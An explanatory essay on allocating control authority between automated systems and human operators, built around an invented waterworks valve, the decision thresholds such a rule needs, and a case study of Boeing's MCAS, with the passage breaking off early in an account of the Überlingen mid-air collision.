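# Allocating authority between automated systems and people: who may act, within what limits and on what evidence

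## What an authority rule must say

An authority rule specifies who may change a given part of a system, within what limits, on what evidence, with what exceptions, and with what remedy if the change turns out to be wrong. Organisations need one wherever software and people can operate the same thing. For example, an autopilot and a pilot can both move an aircraft's tail, and a moderation system and a human moderator can both take down a post. Often nobody has written the whole rule in one place. Part of it is in the code, part in a manual or contract, and part in the habits of whoever is on shift.

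The problem of allocating authority between people and automated systems is older than AI. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to carry out. Both a thermostat and a language model that renews prescriptions meet that definition. An authority rule is harder to write for an AI model, mainly because the model's designers cannot list in advance everything it might do.

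### A valve in a waterworks

A small invented case can introduce the vocabulary. A town's waterworks supplies a low-lying district through one large pipe, and a motorised valve on the pipe controls the flow. Opening the valve too far raises the pressure and bursts old pipes, while closing it too far leaves upper floors without water. An AI reads the gauges, forecasts demand and moves the valve a little every few minutes. A human operator can also move the valve from a control desk.

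The AI and the operator are both *controllers*, meaning that they can issue commands to a system. The valve is a *control surface*. In aviation, that term refers to parts such as rudders and flaps, but here it means anything a controller can change, including a database or a prescription. *Authority* is a controller's permission and technical power to change a given control surface. A controller can have one without the other. An AI might have the valve's password but no permission to use it, or an operator might have permission to move the valve but be unable to because the desk has lost its connection to the motor.

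A *bound* is a limit on the size, rate, number, duration or place of the actions a controller may take. An *evidence threshold* is how strong the evidence must be before the controller may act. A *false alarm* is an action taken when none was needed, and a *miss* is a failure to act when action was needed. An *exception* is a circumstance that changes the ordinary bounds or thresholds, either widening or narrowing the controller's authority.

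*Override* is one controller's power to stop or replace another's command, and *precedence* is the rule for whose command counts when two controllers disagree. Without a precedence rule, an operator can open a valve, an AI can close it two minutes later, and the two can keep undoing each other's work, much as pilots and flight software did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. *Escalation* passes a decision to a controller with more authority. A *fallback* is the simpler controller or safe state that takes over when the usual controller stops or fails. *Reversal* means undoing an action, fully or in part, and an *appeal* is a request by someone affected by an action that another decision-maker review and change it.

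Here is the whole rule for the valve.

| Part of the rule | At the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Controllers and control surface | The AI, the duty operator and the shift supervisor may move the district valve. The AI may move nothing else. |
| Bounds on the AI | 30% to 70% open; at most 5 percentage points in any ten minutes and 15 in any hour. |
| Evidence | Routine moves: two pressure gauges agree. Cutting the flow to 30% for a suspected burst: probability of a burst above 0.1. |
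| Exceptions | A suspected burst lifts the limits on speed, though not the 30% floor. While the fire brigade is drawing water, the AI may not close the valve any further, burst or no burst. |
| Override and precedence | The operator can override the AI at any time, and the supervisor can override both. The AI then leaves the valve alone until a person hands it back. |
| Escalation | Closing below 30% needs the operator's approval. The AI asks once the probability that only closure will stop a flood passes 0.11. The operator approves if, after checking a camera or a caller's report, she thinks such a flood more likely than not. |
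| No answer | After 5 minutes the request goes to the supervisor. After 10 more it lapses. Silence counts as refusal: the valve stays where it is and the AI calls out the repair crew. |
| Fallback | If the gauges disagree, or the AI sends no signal for 60 seconds, a mechanical pressure regulator takes over. |
| Reversal | The operator returns the valve to its logged earlier position. After a full closure, a crew flushes the pipes first. |
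| Record and amendment | The log holds the time, readings, probability, valve positions, approver and version of the rule. Only the chief engineer may change the rule, in writing. |
| Appeal | Any customer may ask an engineer who took no part in the decision to review it. She replies within five working days and can order a different setting or compensation. |
| Practice | The operator works the valve by hand for the first half hour of each shift. |

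The rule needs the fire exception because firefighters opening hydrants cause the same drop in pressure as a burst pipe. Without it, the AI would cut off the district's water during a fire. Both exceptions can apply at once, so the rule must specify which one prevails.

### Justifying, challenging and undoing an action

An action is *defensible* when a record shows that the rule in force allowed it. Suppose the AI cuts the flow at two in the morning because it estimates a 0.15 probability of a burst pipe, but no pipe has burst. The district has low water pressure for an hour unnecessarily, but the action is defensible because the threshold was 0.1 and the log holds the readings behind the estimate. Acting on a probability of 0.05 would have been indefensible, even if a pipe really had burst and cutting the flow had kept the street from flooding.

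This standard is modest, because a bad rule makes bad actions defensible. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper on AI agents, Armesto and Kolb (2026) accept the same limit on their notion of authorisation, since an action can comply with an explicit but harmful policy.

So people outside the control room need to be able to challenge an action and get it changed. An action that allows this is *contestable*. A laundry that lost a morning's work to low pressure must be able to find out that the AI moved the valve, and to reach a reviewer who can act on the complaint. A complaints address that provides neither is not enough. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would class the laundry's appeal as oversight, specifically as remedy. They reserve the word "control" for operational measures that work before or during an action, and they argue that oversight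 can prevent harm only through some control. An appeal may make up for the laundry's lost morning or lead to a better bound, but it cannot stop the valve from closing the first time.

An action is *reversible* to the extent that someone can undo its effects, which is a stricter test than whether they can move the control back. The motor can reopen the valve in a minute, but a full closure drains the pipes. The returning water shakes loose rust and sediment, may carry dirty groundwater that seeped in through cracks, and can't be taken back once people have drunk it.

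### How sure the controller has to be

The 0.1 in the table follows from weighing the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that action is needed, here that a pipe has burst. Let L_false be the loss from a false alarm and L_miss the loss from a miss. If the AI acts, it errs only when no pipe has burst, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If it does nothing, it errs only when a pipe has burst, and the expected loss is p × L_miss. Acting is the better choice when

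(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

Adding p × L_false to both sides gives L_false < p × (L_false + L_miss), and so the AI should act if

**p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)**

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the units can be anything. Suppose an hour of weak pressure is a loss of 1 and a flooded street is a loss of 9. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the AI should cut the flow whenever it estimates the probability of a burst to be above 10%. If its estimates are just above the threshold, about nine in ten of its interventions will be false alarms. The losses justify that many false alarms, but an operator who sees only the false alarms may well conclude that the AI is broken.

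If a burst is so large that the street keeps flooding with the valve at 30%, only full closure will stop it. Full closure on a false alarm puts bad water into people's kitchens, which nobody can undo, so the false-alarm loss rises from 1 to 9. If the loss from further flooding is again 9, the required probability rises from 0.1 to 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5. The whole increase comes from the irreversible harm of a false alarm, because the loss from a miss is unchanged.

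The formula assumes that correct decisions carry no loss and that the controller can only act or wait. Usually it can also ask someone. Suppose that asking carries a loss of 1, from the delay and the demand on the operator's attention, and that the operator always answers correctly. Asking is then worthwhile only if acting and waiting each have an expected loss above 1. For full closure, this is true when p is between 1/9 and 8/9. For the low-risk, reversible cut to 30%, asking is never worthwhile, because even at p = 0.1, where acting and waiting have the same expected loss, that loss is only 0.9. The AI should therefore make small reversible moves without asking and should ask about closure early. A programmer whose AI agent requests approval for every command is delayed and interrupted many times an hour, however little damage the commands could do.

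The same arithmetic would let the AI close the valve alone when its estimate is above 0.89. The rule in the table withholds that authority because a broken gauge can produce an estimate of 0.95 on a dry street, which the formula doesn't account for. The losses are also open to dispute, because somebody chose the numbers 9 and 9 on behalf of two different groups, the people with dirty water and the people with flooded cellars.

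### When nobody answers

Asking also works only if someone replies. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 opinion essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that an autonomous weapon should wait a limited time for authorisation before a high-stakes action, and abort if none arrives. Otherwise, he reasons, any action that finishes before a human can step in happens without authority, whatever the written policy. The waterworks applies the same rule to full closure.

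The opposite default makes sense in some systems. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an automatic system that keeps combat aircraft from flying into the ground. The computer first gives a "pull-up" warning. It does nothing more if the pilot manoeuvres hard, but if he does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. A pilot who does not respond may be unconscious, in which case waiting for him would lose both him and the aircraft.

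Treating silence as refusal can increase the expected loss. If the probability of a large burst is 0.8 and nobody answers the phone, leaving the valve at 30% has an expected loss of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, compared with 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for closing it. The waterworks has good reason to accept the extra 5.4 in expected loss only if it distrusts the 0.8. If its gauges were well tested and its estimates had long been accurate, the better rule would probably be to close the valve when nobody answers.

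### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb build a similar idea into a general definition for AI agents. A *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs to it if four conditions hold: the agent has the right task, relies on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method, and has the institution's authority. Since an agent often has to infer these things from documents and messages, the definition has a probabilistic form. Action a is inside the envelope if

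Pr[all four conditions hold] ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is a score for the action's severity and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. In the ordinary case it rises, so that a more severe action needs a higher probability of being authorised.

This probability is separate from p in the previous calculation. The AI can be 95% sure that a pipe has burst and still be unsure whether it is allowed to operate the valve, because its last message from the fire brigade is an hour old. A controller must meet both thresholds before it acts.

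One worked example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare rises further or a visa problem is possible. The airline data it uses must be less than 15 minutes old. The agent can place a hold on a fare, and releasing the hold reverses this. The company keeps the logs for a year.

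The paper also shows why a rule must cover combinations of actions as well as single actions. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. The valve has an hourly limit for a similar reason. Six moves of 5 points, ten minutes apart, would each satisfy the ten-minute limit but together would take the valve from 60% open to 30% within the hour.

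The definition leaves open who estimates the probability. If the agent does, overconfidence enlarges its authority, most of all for severe actions, where the threshold is supposed to protect people. A second model could check the estimate, but it may share the same errors, and a human checker brings back the burden of asking a person. Someone also has to score severity and choose α. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that the estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed, and propose that tests count unauthorised actions and needless escalations together, but they report no test of their own. Both are executives at a company whose agent systems the paper uses as examples.

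Part of the difficulty goes away where a condition can be checked exactly, such as whether a command would take the valve below 30%. A few lines of fixed code between the AI and the motor can discard every command that would, however confident the AI is. Oktenli wants the binding check to sit outside the model for this reason, since an adversary who can shape a model's inputs can often change what the model treats as permitted. But fixed code cannot distinguish a burst from an open hydrant, so some of the rule will always rest on an estimate.

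### Why a level of automation is not enough

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has an older way of dividing control. In 1951 Paul Fitts edited a list of what humans do better and what machines do better, and designers assigned functions accordingly. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a scale that became far more influential. The simplified version that Inagaki reprints has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

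The scale usefully separates levels 5 and 6, which differ in whether the system may act when a person doesn't respond. But no single level describes the AI's authority over the waterworks valve. The AI is at about level 7 for routine moves and at level 5 for full closure. While the fire brigade is drawing water, only people may close the valve, which is level 1. The scale includes none of the conditions that separate these three cases (the 30% floor, the probability, the hydrants). Nor does a level specify how long the veto lasts or who hears an appeal.

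*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scheme by dividing the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A US National Research Council committee used this kind of division for air traffic control and concluded that machines should do much of the acquiring and analysing, while human controllers kept most of the decisions. The division improves on the earlier scheme for deciding how much of a job to automate, which is the model's purpose, but it does not provide a rule for each control. For example, cutting the flow to 30% and closing the valve are decisions at the same stage, but they need different thresholds and approvers.

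The choice of level can depend on what the designer measures. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant in which level 6 got the work done fastest and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### The operator who only watches

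Several rows of the table depend on a person who can take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why that person may not be able to. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may now be an inexperienced one. When he takes over, he may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target. He is also likely to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of industrial operators and her passage on manual skill gives no figure for how quickly it fades.

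Telling operators to watch more closely does not help much. "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down the readings also fails, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) responds to the weakness of monitoring by moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. People set the rules, constraints and escalation conditions beforehand, then inspect the agent's logs and justifications afterwards and revise the rules. The table is a rule of this kind. It still requires a capable operator, who must step in at short notice when an escalation condition is met. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might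 come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The waterworks operator, possibly at three in the morning, has five minutes to decide whether to close the valve.

That is the reason for the last row of the table. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. Operators would get some of this experience from responding to frequent alarms, but almost none from an AI that needs them to step in only twice a year. The waterworks with the more reliable AI may therefore have to spend more on training.

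## Boeing's MCAS and the limits on an automatic flight control

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software that Boeing added to the flight controls of the 737 MAX, a passenger jet that entered service in 2017. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and on two flights a false sensor reading triggered it repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Boeing had limited the size of each MCAS command and given the pilots an override, but the limit failed partly because using the override allowed MCAS to issue another command.

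### What the software was for

The elevators and the horizontal stabilizer on a 737's tail raise and lower the nose. The elevators move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The stabilizer, the larger surface in front of them, sets the aircraft's balance so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. Adjusting it is called trimming. Pilots trim with electric switches under their thumbs or, if the electric motor is off, by turning a wheel by hand.

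The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to the FAA's (2020) review summary, this made the control column feel too light in a few unusual conditions, such as close to a stall. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its *angle of attack* (the angle at which it meets the air) becomes too large. US rules require the column to get harder to pull as that angle increases. MCAS met this requirement by moving the stabilizer in the nose-down direction, so that a pilot who kept raising the nose had to pull harder. It worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and in normal flight the aircraft should never reach an angle at which MCAS acts.

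MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. The size of a command depended on airspeed, because the stabilizer has less effect when the aircraft is slow. At low speed a single command could reach 2.5 degrees, which took about 9 seconds at that rate.

### More authority on less evidence

The first version of MCAS had much less authority. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. MCAS could activate only when both the angle of attack and the G-force, the extra load in a tight turn, exceeded set values. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*, which relays a New York Times investigation, identifies the instruments that measured them as angle-of-attack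 vanes and accelerometers.

In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall. A slow approach to a stall produces no high G-force, which is presumably why Boeing stopped requiring high G-force for MCAS to activate. MCAS also had to move the stabilizer farther at lower speeds. Together, these changes allowed MCAS to act on the reading of one angle-of-attack vane and move the stabilizer four times as far as before.

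The aircraft had two vanes, one on each side of the nose, and MCAS used one per flight, alternating between them. Vanes are exposed and easily damaged. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged such sensors on US aircraft.

Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer once per activation and had less power to lower the nose. The tanker's pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column. Pulling back also stops an automatic nose-down command on older 737s, but Boeing disabled this cutout on the MAX while MCAS was acting. Pilots are usually pulling back when the angle of attack is high, so the cutout would have cancelled MCAS whenever it was supposed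 to work.

Some Boeing engineers noticed the weaknesses. One asked in December 2015 whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim, another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". That month an engineer assured others that MCAS shuts down immediately if the angle-of-attack reading is faulty. This was wrong for the faults that later mattered, because the air-data computer could detect a broken circuit and label the reading invalid, but it passed on the reading of a bent or miscalibrated vane as valid.

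Information about MCAS's larger authority also failed to reach some of the people who needed it. Senior managers approved the change on the morning of 30 March 2016. A few hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and an official who had not heard of the redesign agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew of it. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the wider operating range on numerous occasions and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests, but an international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe it. The committee's staff found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

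### How one bad reading became many commands

On a flight with a faulty vane, the original software worked as follows.

1. The vane gives a false high reading, which the flight control computer accepts as valid.
2. Once the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, for up to about 9 seconds.
3. The pilot pulls on the column and presses the thumb switch to trim the nose back up. The pilot's switch has priority, so MCAS stops.
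4. The pilot releases the switch, and the release resets MCAS.
5. Five seconds later the reading is still high, so MCAS begins another full-sized command, starting from wherever the stabilizer now is.

Steps 3 to 5 then repeat. With the reading stuck high, only the pilot's own trimming could reset MCAS, so it would have issued just one command if the pilot never touched the trim switch. If the pilot trimmed briefly and let go, MCAS issued another.

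Boeing had put a bound on each command but none on their sum. Let c be the size of a command and r the amount that the pilot trims back each time. After n commands and n − 1 corrections, the stabilizer has moved by

n × c − (n − 1) × r

If each MCAS command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position after the first command, 3.5 after the second and 4.5 after the third. Each further cycle adds another degree until the stabilizer reaches its limit. To prevent this buildup, the pilot must fully reverse every command. The FAA found that after several commands the stabilizer was so far out of position that pilots could not compensate with the elevators alone.

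On Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Twenty uncorrected commands of 2.5 degrees would total 50 degrees, far more than the stabilizer can travel. The crew must therefore have undone or cut short most of them, and they had to keep doing so for as long as the angle-of-attack reading stayed high.

### How fast pilots would react

According to Boeing's documents, a pilot typically took about 4 seconds to react to an erroneous MCAS activation. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moves about 1.1 degrees in that time, less than half of the largest MCAS command.

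The same documents recorded a much slower reaction in a simulator in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. He judged the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. In the final design, MCAS could have completed even its largest command in that time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeated the test result in six updates of the document between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

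In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The company told the committee that its experts had considered a faulty vane causing repeated activations and concluded that crews would manage with well-understood techniques. In effect, Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly when it could have installed a second sensor. A typical reaction time is a poor basis for that decision, because the danger comes from slow reactions. If one crew in a hundred took more than 10 seconds, about one false activation in a hundred could end as it did in the simulator, even if the median crew was quick.

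Conditions on the accident flights were also harder than in Boeing's simulator tests. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that the tests had moved the stabilizer without reproducing the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. On Lion Air 610, the same false reading set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and produced wrong speeds and altitudes on the displays. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

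### What the two crews faced

The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight met the same fault, used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and landed at their planned destination. The FAA concluded from this that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could work out the problem. One crew was weak evidence for that conclusion, and the next crew to fly the aircraft did not work it out. In November 2018 the agency ordered airlines to put a revised cutout procedure in the flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS, though Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

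The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. According to Ethiopia's 2019 preliminary report, they disconnected the trim motor after the second MCAS command and then found that they could not trim by hand. On older 737s, one of the two switches disconnects the computer's trim commands but leaves the pilots' thumb switches working, whereas on the MAX either switch disconnects both. The crew had therefore stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was still out of position and they had only the hand wheel to move it back.

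A commenter on the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that set the terms for the aircraft's return to service, wrote that moving the stabilizer one degree takes 15 turns of the manual trim wheel. At that rate, undoing a single 2.5-degree MCAS command takes about 37 turns. The FAA attributes the heavy forces on Flight 302's wheel to a badly mistrimmed stabilizer combined with excessive airspeed. According to the preliminary report, flight recorder data show that the electric trim later worked again, and MCAS issued its last nose-down command about five seconds after the pilots' final trim input.

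Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the crew bore for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. In its final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands from a false reading and described the system's activation as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued in its published comments that the crew could have recovered by properly following existing procedures. It wanted the report to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their handling of engine thrust. France's accident investigators, the BEA, also faulted the crew for trimming too little, leaving the thrust too high, and not carrying out the unreliable airspeed checklist before MCAS first acted.

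The FAA's explanation of the wheel forces supports the criticism about speed, and better flying might well have saved Flight 302. But if a system needs a startled crew to take several correct actions in quick succession while a stall warning is going off, some crew will eventually fail to take them. For the redesign, the FAA decided that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

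### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the grounding in November 2020. Its review identified seven safety issues.

| Issue | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS. | MCAS compares both sensors. |
| Pilot trimming reset MCAS, which then issued a new command. | MCAS acts once per high-angle event. |
| Repeated commands could exceed what the elevators can counter. | A limit covers the total stabilizer movement. |
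| Crews could not manage the stabilizer along with the other effects of a failed sensor. | Boeing revised or added eight procedures and proposed more training. |
| The warning that the two sensors disagree worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. | The warning works on every MAX. |
| A rare computer fault could also drive the stabilizer too far. | Two flight computers check each other's trim commands. |
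| Nobody noticed that Lion Air's replacement sensor was miscalibrated. | Repairs end with an independent check, and airlines tested the sensors on every aircraft before its return to service. |

If the readings from the two sensor vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. A warning light comes on, and mechanics must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow on the two sides of the nose. Loosening the limit would let larger sensor errors through, but tightening it would shut MCAS down more often on healthy aircraft.

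Readings that pass this test go through *middle-value selection*. The software compares the two current readings with its own previous output and uses the middle value of the three. Suppose the good vane reads a steady 5 degrees while the faulty one swings between 1 and 9. They never differ by more than 4 degrees, so the comparison finds no fault. If the previous output was 5, the middle value stays at 5, whereas an average would swing between 3 and 7. A steady error smaller than 5.5 degrees can still get through, as one commenter objected. The FAA replied that it had tested offsets up to that size and found the aircraft safe.

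MCAS may now activate only once in each high-angle event. A new event begins only after the measured angle falls well below the threshold and then rises past it again. When a pilot trims, MCAS pauses but no longer resets. If the angle is still increasing when the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may continue, but its total movement for the event can't exceed that of a single command, which is at most 2.5 degrees.

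A further limit, absent from the original design, covers repeated activations. The software stores the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acts and compares it with the current position. If the difference reaches a set value, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. That value is set to leave enough elevator movement for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without trimming or using the cutout switches. The limit applies however many commands MCAS issues and however little the pilots trim back. The stored position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. Given the other changes, the FAA doesn't expect MCAS ever to reach the limit.

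MCAS also reverses its own stabilizer movements more precisely. When the angle of attack falls again, the software returns the stabilizer to its earlier position. If a pilot has trimmed in the meantime, MCAS removes only what it has added since the pilot's last input, which preserves the pilot's setting.

As a result, MCAS usually shuts down when there is a fault, which is acceptable only if the aircraft can fly safely without it. The FAA holds that the MAX needs MCAS to meet the handling rules when everything works, but not to continue flying and land safely after a failure. Without MCAS, the control column feels lighter near a stall than the rules require, but the pilot can still push the nose down.

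### How many sensors should agree

Many commenters on the FAA's order, including the British Airline Pilots' Association and relatives of those killed on Flight 302, wanted at least three angle-of-attack values. When two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong, but with three it can go by the majority and keep working.

The benefit of a third sensor can be calculated. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm with probability f and a miss with probability m, both small, and that sensors fail independently. If either of two sensors can trigger action, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)² = 2f − f², or about 2f. The pair misses only if both sensors miss, which has probability m². If both sensors must agree, the probability of a false alarm is f² and the probability of a miss is about 2m. If any two of three sensors can trigger action, a false alarm requires at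 least two false readings, which has probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³, or about 3f². By the same reasoning, the probability of a miss is about 3m².

In the last two columns, f and m are both 0.01. The columns show the number of false alarms in 10,000 cases where no action is needed and the number of misses in 10,000 cases where action is needed.

| Rule | False alarm | Miss | False alarms per 10,000 | Misses per 10,000 |
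|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | f | m | 100 | 100 |
| One of two | ≈ 2f | m² | 199 | 1 |
| Two of two | f² | ≈ 2m | 1 | 199 |
| Two of three | ≈ 3f² | ≈ 3m² | 3 | 3 |

The redesigned MCAS is roughly a two-of-two system. It has about twice as many misses as a single sensor and a hundredth of the false alarms. A miss leaves the control column too light, whereas a false alarm pushes the nose down, so weighing the losses as for the waterworks valve favours accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms. A two-of-three rule would cut the misses from 199 to 3, but the FAA saw no need for MCAS to keep working after a sensor failure. That reasoning would not be acceptable for a system that an aircraft needs in order to land safely, because such a system has to survive any single failure.

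Real sensors are not fully independent. The same ice, or the same mistake in a repair shop, can affect them all. Let β be the share of each sensor's false alarms that comes from such a common cause, and assume that the cause affects every sensor at once. The false-alarm probability for two of two becomes about

β × f + (1 − β)² × f²

With f still at 0.01 and β at 0.05 (an invented figure), this is 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 6 false alarms per 10,000 instead of 1. Under the two-of-three rule, it is about 8 instead of 3. As sensors improve, the shared cause accounts for a larger proportion of false alarms. If f falls to 0.001, independent sensors under the two-of-two rule would give one false alarm in a million cases, but the shared cause alone would add 50. A third sensor of the same kind would not prevent those 50. A different kind of evidence might help, such as the accelerometers in the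 first MCAS design or an angle calculated from other instruments, which some commenters proposed.

The FAA considered one shared fault, simultaneous damage to both vanes, which it considers very unlikely. When a vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor drops and causes a high reading, so two broken vanes could agree on a false high angle. Comparing the sensors would not protect against this, so safety would depend on the limits on MCAS. It would activate once, and the pilots could control the aircraft with the column or the trim switches.

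### When one sensor is enough

As an exception to the two-sensor rule, MCAS continues with one sensor if the air-data computer detects an electrical failure in the other sensor's circuit and labels that sensor's reading invalid. The software then skips the comparison and the middle-value selection. The pilots see the warning light when they run a descent checklist.

Several commenters, including the British pilots' association and Turkey's aviation authority, objected to letting MCAS operate after sensor failures. The FAA answered that a second, undetected failure on the same flight would be extremely improbable. It added that such a failure would cause only one activation, which its own pilots and engineers had tested and found manageable.

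The bound makes this a much smaller risk than the original design, but the case for accepting it at all is weaker. The FAA justifies the exception as a way to keep MCAS available, along with Speed Trim, the older function that adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes. Yet the agency had rejected a third sensor, arguing that the aircraft can safely finish a flight without either function. By that reasoning, little would be lost if MCAS also shut down whenever one sensor was known to have failed.

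## The Überlingen collision and the rule that pilots follow the machine

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend if it predicts a collision. On most aircraft, a TCAS instruction has no effect until a pilot carries it out, whereas Boeing's MCAS moved the stabilizer itself. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. TCAS had instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb while an air traffic controller was telling them to descend, and the rules did not make clear which instruction took precedence.

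### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance and altitude from the replies, so it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. It then estimates how long the two aircraft have until their closest approach. Engineers call this time tau, and in its simplest form

**tau = distance / closing speed**

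The aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots (nautical miles per hour). When they were 9.94 nautical miles apart, tau was 9.94 / 710 hours, or about 50 seconds.

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* is a spoken "traffic, traffic", which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. The FAA gives its threshold as 20 seconds near the ground, where aircraft routinely fly close together, rising to 48 seconds at cruising altitude. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Its threshold rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 at cruising altitude.

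A test based only on time would miss a slow convergence. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of 90 seconds, but a turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which for traffic advisories ranges from 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles. It also checks altitude and withholds a resolution advisory if the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

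The software projects both a climb and a descent to choose between them. If both would give enough vertical separation, it picks the one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. A standard climb or descend advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute, and the software assumes that the pilot will start within five seconds. If the conflict persists, a stronger advisory calls for 2,500 feet per minute.

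When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio. One transmits its chosen direction and the other takes the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a tie-break makes one switch. A pilot who receives "climb" can therefore infer that the other crew has probably just received "descend".

### The collision

The German accident investigators (BFU) reconstructed the night in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Two air traffic controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two desks and on two radio frequencies, with a delayed Airbus on one frequency and the Boeing and the Tupolev on the other. Because of maintenance, his radar screen could not display its usual collision warning, and he did not know this. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict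 two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him, but could not get through.

The Boeing and the Tupolev were both at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The BFU calculated that the Zurich controller should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute before he did.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
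| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. |
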